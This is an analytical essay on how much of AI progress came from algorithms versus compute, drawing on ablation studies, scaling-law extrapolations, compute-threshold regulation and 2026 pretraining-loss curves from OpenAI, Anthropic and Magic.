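If algorithms had really become 22,000 times more efficient, it should be possible to say which changes were responsible. Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tried to do this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which they released in November 2025 and have since revised. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one modern component with an older one and measure how much more compute training then takes. On a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they found these gains:

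- 1.87 for a newer way of normalising, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range.
- 1.67 for AdamW, a newer rule for updating the parameters.
- 1.44 for a newer way of representing the order of the tokens.
- 1.17 for a newer activation function, a simple calculation that each layer applies to its intermediate results.
- Less than 1.05 for the choice between common learning-rate schedules.

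The combined gains were also smaller than the separate gains implied. When the team put back four of the older components at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, not the 3.55 predicted from the separate gains. The components of a 2017 transformer presumably worked well together, so one old part in a modern network does more harm than a complete old set. The whole modern transformer was more efficient than an LSTM by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenisers included, the total was about 76.

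The team found much of the missing factor when they varied the amount of compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. A transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the refinements since 2017 seem roughly scale-invariant.

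The team found one other scale-dependent change, the move from Kaplan's advice on dividing a compute budget to Hoffmann's. They used Hoffmann's formula to calculate the gain instead of measuring it. Following Kaplan's advice wasted little compute at the sizes his team had tested, but more in larger runs. The calculation assumes that developers followed this advice, and it is unclear how many did.

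Gundlach's team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Kaplan's ratio of text to parameters to Hoffmann's | 3.7 |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The gains multiply, so it makes sense to compare their logarithms. On that basis, the first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of about 6.5, which might come from better data, better tokenisers, many small improvements or errors in the extrapolation. With only 10¹⁶ operations, the same decade of ideas produced a gain of about 20 times, less than the 32 times the team attributes to ten years of Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips.

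The total gain is much less certain than the finding that the two scale-dependent changes make up most of it. By the 6ND rule, the largest runs used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation covers a factor of about 65,000. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ operations. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the ones tested. But the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in all the tests with different exponents.

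The 2024 paper estimated that the transformer was worth a factor of 7.2 and about a fifth of all progress in algorithms. In Gundlach's reconstruction it accounts for 72 per cent, and it became so valuable largely because developers later bought far more compute. As in the invented example of two models and one technique, most of the gain required both the idea and the scale.

### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

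The writer Steve Byrnes used these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, to attack two popular figures. One was the eight-month halving time. The other was a guess by Amodei in 2025 that algorithmic progress was now worth about a factor of 4 a year. Byrnes sorts progress into five kinds:

1. Improvements to the core learning algorithm. The transformer made a huge difference, but Byrnes guesses that everything since 2018 adds up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30 per cent a year.
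2. Methods that let a model handle much longer passages of text. He thinks these are very important but can't put a number on them.
3. Optimisations for particular hardware. These take endless work, but they have a ceiling, because a processor cannot be more than 100 per cent busy.
4. Better data, including experts' work and distillation.
5. Changes that "efficiency" does not describe well, such as RLHF, long reasoning, tools and the ability to process images.

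He objects to the halving time because it can make a single old idea look like continuous progress. If developers had adopted the C^(1/6) method once and then used ten times more compute each year, its measured gain would have risen by 47 per cent a year with no new ideas. One commenter replied, correctly in principle, that the statistics should separate the effect of the date from the effect of compute, since Ho's data include large and small models from the same years. But date and compute tended to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The preferred model also assumed that progress was equally fast at every scale, and versions that let the exponents change fitted the data almost as well.

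Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure involves double counting, because Amodei included ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. Suppose a developer keeps its processors 60 per cent busy. It doubles their number, and utilisation drops to 40 per cent because the processors spend longer waiting for one another. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60 per cent. The developer is now doing twice as many operations as before, but counting the new processors as a doubling of compute and the engineers' work as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain gives a threefold increase.

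This is a real risk for anyone who multiplies the two kinds of growth together, but there is little evidence that Amodei made the mistake. He expressed his gains in money, for example as the same coding score for $5 million instead of $10 million, and better use of the hardware does save money. Byrnes says he is still confused about what Amodei meant.

Commenters raised several other objections:

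- Amodei was estimating the current rate, and he put the rate in 2020 at only 1.68. Byrnes replied that Amodei must still believe in a total of at least 3,000 over seven years. That seems too high. If the rate had climbed steadily from 1.68 to 4, the total would be about 800.
- The field has produced more than 40 innovations, and Gundlach's team tested only six. One of the others, an optimiser called Muon, may be worth a factor of 2 by itself. One of the paper's authors answered that Muon and several more came after the period it covers. That is a good defence of the paper, but it also means that the paper says little about progress since 2023.
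- Gopher, from 2021, reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023, and it used neither distillation nor synthetic data. The commenter saw this as a sign of large gains beyond better data. Byrnes pointed out that Gopher's developers had about 20 times as much text from books. The older model also won, so the example is poor evidence of progress over time.
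- RLHF and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks do count as efficiency, because a small model that has had this training can match a much larger one that hasn't. This is how Davidson's team priced InstructGPT, and it works only if some larger untrained model would in fact match the small one.

The commenter who cited Gopher also gave figures that support Byrnes on hardware. In published large training runs from 2019 to 2025, developers used between 30 and 55 per cent of their processors' theoretical capacity, with no clear upward trend. Engineers' improvements apparently only offset the efficiency lost as clusters grew.

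### Does an exchange rate turn ideas into scaling?

A defender of scaling could still argue that the conversion itself proves them right. If the transformer was worth 352 times more compute, it did what more compute would have done, and progress is growth in effective compute, whatever its source.

But this conversion gives an exchange rate and doesn't identify a cause. Insulation that keeps a house warm on half the gas is worth as much as doubling the gas supply, but the house isn't warm because its owner burned more gas. Likewise, Ho's team estimated that effective compute grew 22-billion-fold, of which a factor of about a million came from compute that developers bought. The remaining factor is the extra compute they would have had to buy without new ideas.

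The estimates of that remainder also include more than ideas. Ho's method counts as progress whatever the date explains after accounting for model size and the amount of text. That includes better text, which Ho and colleagues could not separate from better algorithms, and longer context. By their rough calculation, longer context could have lowered the loss by 10 to 60 per cent as much as all measured progress did. The remainder would also include any gradual change in how researchers ran the tests.

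Small errors in the exchange rate then become large errors in the result. When Ho and colleagues returned to the question in 2025, with the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, they modelled a model's capability as k log(F) + b, where F is its training compute and b the quality of its recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of

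exp(Δb/k)

Halving k squares this factor. If Δb is 0.3, a k of 0.2 gives 4.5 times a year and a k of 0.1 gives 20. The team had enough data to estimate k for only three model families. They got 5 times a year from the first Llama models, 4 from Llama 2 and 20 from Llama 3.1, and did not know why the Llama 3.1 figure was so different. They also assumed that the rate was the same at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this.

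The choice of reference matters as much. Gundlach's team imagine a company that trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing the recipe. Its methods appear to become 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but remain twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout. Both comparisons are correct, but only the second shows whether the company's researchers have found anything new. The estimate also depends on the level of performance being matched. A simple check in Ho's 2024 paper found that the compute later models needed to match Nvidia's Megatron-LM halved about every 15 months, compared with about every 6 months for GPT-2.

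Current estimates of algorithmic progress therefore differ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of 3x a year for pretraining, and of 3.5x and 10x a year for the whole process of making a model. It also cites Gundlach's estimates of 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier. Over five years, 3x a year compounds to 243x and 10x a year to 100,000x. Some of the difference is real, since post-training has improved a great deal, but forecasters who say "algorithmic progress" may mean any of these rates.

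Sometimes f has no value, because the old method levels off below the new result and no amount of compute would close the gap. A likely case is the more precise arithmetic that raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in Khatri's experiments. If the fitted curves are right, the old recipe would never have reached 0.55 on that model, however long the run. Davidson's team declined to estimate a compute equivalent for many agent systems for a similar reason. A bare language model cannot run code or browse the web, so there is no larger bare model to compare with an agent that can.

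The conversion therefore doesn't help the narrow reading of "just scaling", which holds the recipe fixed, because an idea's compute equivalent measures how much the recipe changed. The intermediate reading holds up a little better. Money buys physical compute quite reliably but ideas much less so, and in Gundlach's reconstruction two changes in about a decade supplied most of the gain. Those changes look like the occasional discoveries that would count against this reading. But once somebody had found the transformer, further spending kept increasing its advantage, and a company with good scaling curves could have forecast that.

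### What official counts of compute include

Regulators also use training compute as a measure of what a model can do, but they count physical operations and don't adjust for better methods. If a law sets a threshold and algorithms improve threefold a year, after three years a developer can get the same capability with one twenty-seventh of the compute. Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind staff, considers this the easier problem because policymakers could lower the threshold from time to time. Deciding which operations to count is harder.

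The usual way to measure training compute is to add up the operations used in pretraining and post-training. President Biden's executive order on AI, no longer in force, did this and left out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU's AI Act includes. The choice of what to count hardly mattered when legislators drafted the Act, because pretraining then made up 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute. Suppose both rules set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ on training and another 2.25 × 10²⁴ on generating synthetic text. The total of 1.125 × 10²⁵ puts the model above the threshold under the European rule, but it falls below the threshold under the American one, which counts only the training.

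Compute counts usually leave out other inputs. Besides the teacher's compute in distillation, Epoch AI mentions using models to grade and filter text, and training and running reward models, which can involve generating millions of answers. For Kimi K2, a Chinese model, the developers had models generate whole training environments, including the tasks, tools and rubrics, and it is not obvious how an official count should treat that.

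Adding up operations also gives each one equal weight. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10 per cent more training compute. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest MATH problems. Some of that improvement came from longer answers, whose inference compute is not included in the training total. Epoch AI thinks that using the same additional training compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

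Epoch AI still thinks compute thresholds are useful, because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and an auditor can check the figure afterwards. A threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. It works less well for improvements that other people make later. Many of the techniques whose gains Davidson's team converted into compute need little or no extra training, so anyone with access to a model can add them after its developer has reported the compute.

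## How much of the frontier's gains came from pretraining

The leading AI companies seldom publish how much compute they used to train a model, and for years they didn't disclose how good their base models were either. Outsiders could see that finished models were improving but had to guess which stage of training was responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic released some of the missing data in late 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Comparing these losses with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a rough idea of how much progress came with better pretraining.

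### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI scored 13 base models on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

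A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40 per cent would have a loss of 0.91. At a loss of 0.99 the probability would be 37 per cent, and at 0.76 it would be 47 per cent. These differences look small, but much of any program is easy to predict, so the improvement is presumably concentrated in the tokens that take some understanding to predict.

RL cannot affect these figures directly, because it comes after pretraining. A chain of thought does not help either, because the test gives the model existing code and measures the probability it assigns to the next token before it generates any text. RL can still affect the loss indirectly if a developer trains its next base model on solutions written by an RL-trained model.

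Both companies published their curves as part of a debate about safety. Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He thinks the techniques developers add after pretraining are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining creates. Kaplan agrees that loss is excellent for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but thinks it leaves out too much to be the basis for a limit.

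### Nearly three years of flat loss

OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4, in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, in December 2025. In Cotra and Denain's fit, it fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026, or about 0.09 over the four years from 2022 to 2025. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone.

Capability rose steeply over the same period. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's own estimate for o3 is nearer 147, but the gap is about as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 with either figure. Lorica attributes much of the gain to RL. Some of it also depended on longer answers, as in Ord's comparison of two Claude models.

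In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), an essay on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. His one exception is GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025. He seems right about the source of the capability gains, but it doesn't follow that pretraining had stopped working.

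GPT-4.5's loss was similar to that of the 2026 model GPT-5.5. Its larger size had therefore lowered the loss about as much as the 2020 scaling law predicts, but many users found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI could gain more from post-training a smaller model. The flat stretch in loss between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 therefore reflects which models OpenAI chose to build and sell, and is weak evidence of the lowest loss it could have reached.

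Pretraining methods may also have improved without lowering the loss. OpenAI charged less for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, which suggests that GPT-4o took less compute to run. If GPT-4o reached the same loss as GPT-4, OpenAI had used better methods to reduce the compute needed to run the model. That would also have reduced the compute needed for RL.

A change of tokenizer could also hide some progress. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950 under the new one, and two models predict the whole file equally well. Their total loss is the same, but the newer model's is divided among fewer tokens, so if the older model's loss is 0.91 per token, the newer one's is 0.96. That difference of 0.05 is more than half of the decline that Cotra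 and Denain's fit gives for 2022 to 2025. Measuring loss per byte of text would remove the problem.

### When capability sped up

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch AI's capability index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the change in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, but OpenAI did not announce o1, its first reasoning model, until September 2024. Either the April estimate is several months too early or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

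Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability. It fitted each curve only to early data, checked how well the curve predicted scores over the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the process. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described the scores on ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The line for reasoning models started higher and was about two to three times steeper.

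The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It tests whether models can write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, with only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed recent RL at work under such tight limits. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. But the three measures that did show acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, so they may overstate how much progress sped up elsewhere.

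This evidence bears on the intermediate reading of "just scaling". We would expect a steeper line after 2024 if companies had found another input with predictable returns and kept buying more of it. The initial jump looks more like a discovery. Epoch AI cannot separate the effect of RL from that of longer answers, since developers increased both within a few months. Several other accelerating curves also fitted nearly as well on individual measures.

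In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a collection of notes begun two years earlier, that the acceleration of 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Many people attributed Anthropic's change to coding agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist suggests it could simply be the effect of large-scale RL, which arrived later than at OpenAI. The frontier is not moving four times as fast as it did before 2024, as it would be if coding agents had doubled the pace on top of the earlier doubling from RL.

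I find no reason in ECI alone to reject that explanation, though it needs one qualification.

Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February 2025, but the trend didn't change until late 2025. That delay makes sense only if RL had to reach a large scale first. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, Kaplan writes that large-scale RL brought large gains on ECI but almost no change in loss.

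### Progress at a fixed loss

Researchers can download many open-weight base models and measure their loss for themselves. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each one's base model in a way that does not depend on the tokenizer, then fitted a formula that predicts a finished model's ECI from that loss and the release date:

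ECI ≈ a − b × (base model's loss) + 6.9 × (years)

Here a and b are constants. If two models have base models with the same loss, the one released a year later scores about 6.9 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Ivanov divides the first figure by the second and concludes that progress at a fixed loss was 52 per cent as fast as progress overall (interval 35 to 75 per cent).

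About half of the recent progress in open models therefore did not come from lower loss. That half may include better RL, better instruction tuning, more inference compute and distillation from stronger closed models. The estimate uses release date as a proxy for all of these. It also leaves out the initial jump from chat to reasoning models, because every model in the sample was already a reasoning model. Including that jump would probably have reduced pretraining's share.

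Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models, but OpenAI's scores give a similar figure. GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That is 39 points above GPT-4o, and OpenAI gained 20 to 22 of those points by o3, while the loss stayed roughly the same. The remaining points came mostly while the loss was falling, but OpenAI was also improving its post-training then, so they can't all be attributed to pretraining.

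### What happened in 2026

In Cotra and Denain's fit, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model that also appears in OpenAI's chart. METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The ratio is sensitive to the fit because the earlier rate was so close to zero. An earlier rate of 0.044 a year, for example, would halve the ratio to about three and a half.

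The comparison with GPT-4.5 also makes the break less dramatic. GPT-5.5 only returned to a loss that OpenAI had reached about a year earlier with GPT-4.5, a larger model, so a line through the lowest loss to date would start falling sooner and bend less in 2026. Some of the later decline was clearly new, however, because OpenAI has now reached a loss below 0.8.

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. Techkoll reports that METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so nobody can tell from the curves whose base models are better.

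The pseudonymous writer gw offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the OpenAI break in *gw's Shortform* (2026). gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied the improvements its researchers had built up, and then used processors it already had for several larger runs. About five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for a very large run, which outside estimates put at three or four months. gw does not claim to be certain that this is what happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

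The size of the fall is plausible too. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 for compute, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes

(0.91 / 0.76)^(1/0.05) ≈ 37

times as much effective compute. If pretraining methods improve threefold a year, two years of unused research supplies a factor of nine, and about four times as much physical compute supplies the rest. The exponent for OpenAI's code is unknown and may be quite different, so the 37 is only a rough guide. But neither factor would have to be extraordinary.

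AI systems that help with research may also have contributed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the extra labour from AI has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research, though he attributes some of the recent acceleration to progress becoming easier, as it did with RL. His figure draws on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the case properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. METR also wrote that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

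Anthropic's loss seems to have bent less sharply than OpenAI's, even though Anthropic's researchers also had very capable coding agents. This suggests that AI assistance was not the main cause of the break and favours an explanation specific to OpenAI, such as a backlog of research and delayed large runs. The evidence is weak, though, because the test data differed.

Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. The test set is small, as OpenAI admits, and consists of code, which developers have emphasised more in training their recent models. A model can get better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. Ivanov found that his result hardly changed when he measured loss on web text or miscellaneous documents instead of code. This supports using loss as a general measure, but he did not test OpenAI's models. The tokenizer is a less likely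 explanation, since the change that Mowshowitz mentions came with GPT-4o, nearly two years before the break. A focus on code may well have exaggerated the fall in 2026, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

### Why capability did not speed up again

If a lower loss makes models more capable, a sudden fall in loss should show up in their scores. Neither ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break in early 2026. OpenAI's best models gained just over 20 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, and slightly under 20 in the next seventeen months.

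Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note of 5 December, which METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports. As Techkoll describes it, they think models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens. One model may turn another 10,000 tokens of reasoning into a correct solution while another makes no progress. Benchmarks that let models write at length reward this skill, which the loss does not measure. If this is right, OpenAI's models improved mainly at using tokens until 2025 and mainly at prediction in 2026.

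For example, suppose capability rose by 15 points a year, with better use of tokens contributing 13 points in 2025 and 5 in 2026, and lower loss contributing 2 and then 10. The overall trend would show no break even though both causes had changed a lot. This requires one source to slow down just as the other speeds up, which would be a coincidence unless the two are connected. They might be, because a company has limited processors and researchers, and moving them to pretraining leaves fewer for RL. Ord had also expected the easy gains from RL to run out around this time.

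A simpler possibility is that the 2026 fall in loss is partly an artefact of code, which would leave less to explain. ECI also depends on how its statistical model spaces out difficult benchmarks, and it may not reflect a recent change until more of the new models have results on more of those benchmarks.

The mismatch also shows that the loss is a poor guide to particular abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki has now made a prediction of this kind, that models will gain further transformative capabilities at a loss between about 0.70 and 0.68, but he didn't name the capabilities, which makes it harder to test. At the 2026 rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months.

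### Loss against compute

The years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 are a clear counterexample to the narrow reading of "just scaling", which holds the recipe fixed. Capability rose steeply at OpenAI in that period, mainly because of RL, while its base models hardly improved. The fall in loss since then supports the narrow reading only if it came from larger runs of the old recipe, and better data or a better optimiser would also have lowered the loss. OpenAI's chart gives dates but not training compute, so it is equally consistent with a 37-fold increase in compute with no new ideas and a 37-fold improvement in methods with no extra compute. Raschka would like to see the same plot with compute on the horizontal axis, and suggests that unglamorous choices, such as the share of code in the training mix, may explain some of the gains.

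The start-up Magic has published a plot like that for its own models. These are some of the results in Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), with loss in bits per byte:

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Loss on private code |
|---|---|---|
| Magic, smaller run | 1.1 × 10²² | 0.222 |
| Magic, middle run | 1.6 × 10²³ | 0.202 |
| Magic, larger run | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.194 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.202 |

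Magic used the same recipe for all three of its runs, so the fall in loss from 0.202 to 0.194 came from using ten times the compute. Its middle run matched DeepSeek's model with about a sixtieth of the compute, or a forty-eighth by Magic's fitted curve. That difference comes from the recipe, including the choice of data. Improvements from compute and from the recipe would look alike on a chart of loss against date.

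Magic's training recipe became 505 times more efficient between late 2024 and September 2026, including a factor of 24 in about the last two months. The company tested changes to the architecture, optimiser, training objective and data on three model sizes, then combined tens of them that seemed likely to help at scale. Research can therefore lower the loss abruptly when a developer puts many improvements into one large run, as gw supposes OpenAI did.

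The saving also depends on the test text. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, it was a factor of 120 on computer-science papers and 21 on mathematics papers. Magic chose its data to build models that write code and do AI research. A company that measures its progress only on its own code could easily get an unrepresentative figure.

On Amodei's broad reading, clever methods matter little. The loss curves can't test that claim because they don't separate general improvements in data from clever changes to the architecture or optimiser. The WeirdML results count slightly more against that reading, because gains from truly general training should appear there too.

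Even if the axis showed compute, it would be hard to separate the gains from pretraining and RL. Magic briefly trained its middle and larger models with RL on mathematics, then tested them on difficult competition problems. The middle model solved 31 per cent and the larger one 72 per cent, although their losses differed by only 4 per cent on code and 9 per cent on worked mathematical reasoning. Magic set the RL budget as a share of each model's pretraining compute, so the larger model probably also received more RL. Still, a small improvement in the base model can evidently accompany a large one after RL, and some of o3's gain over GPT-4o may also have depended on how good the base model was.
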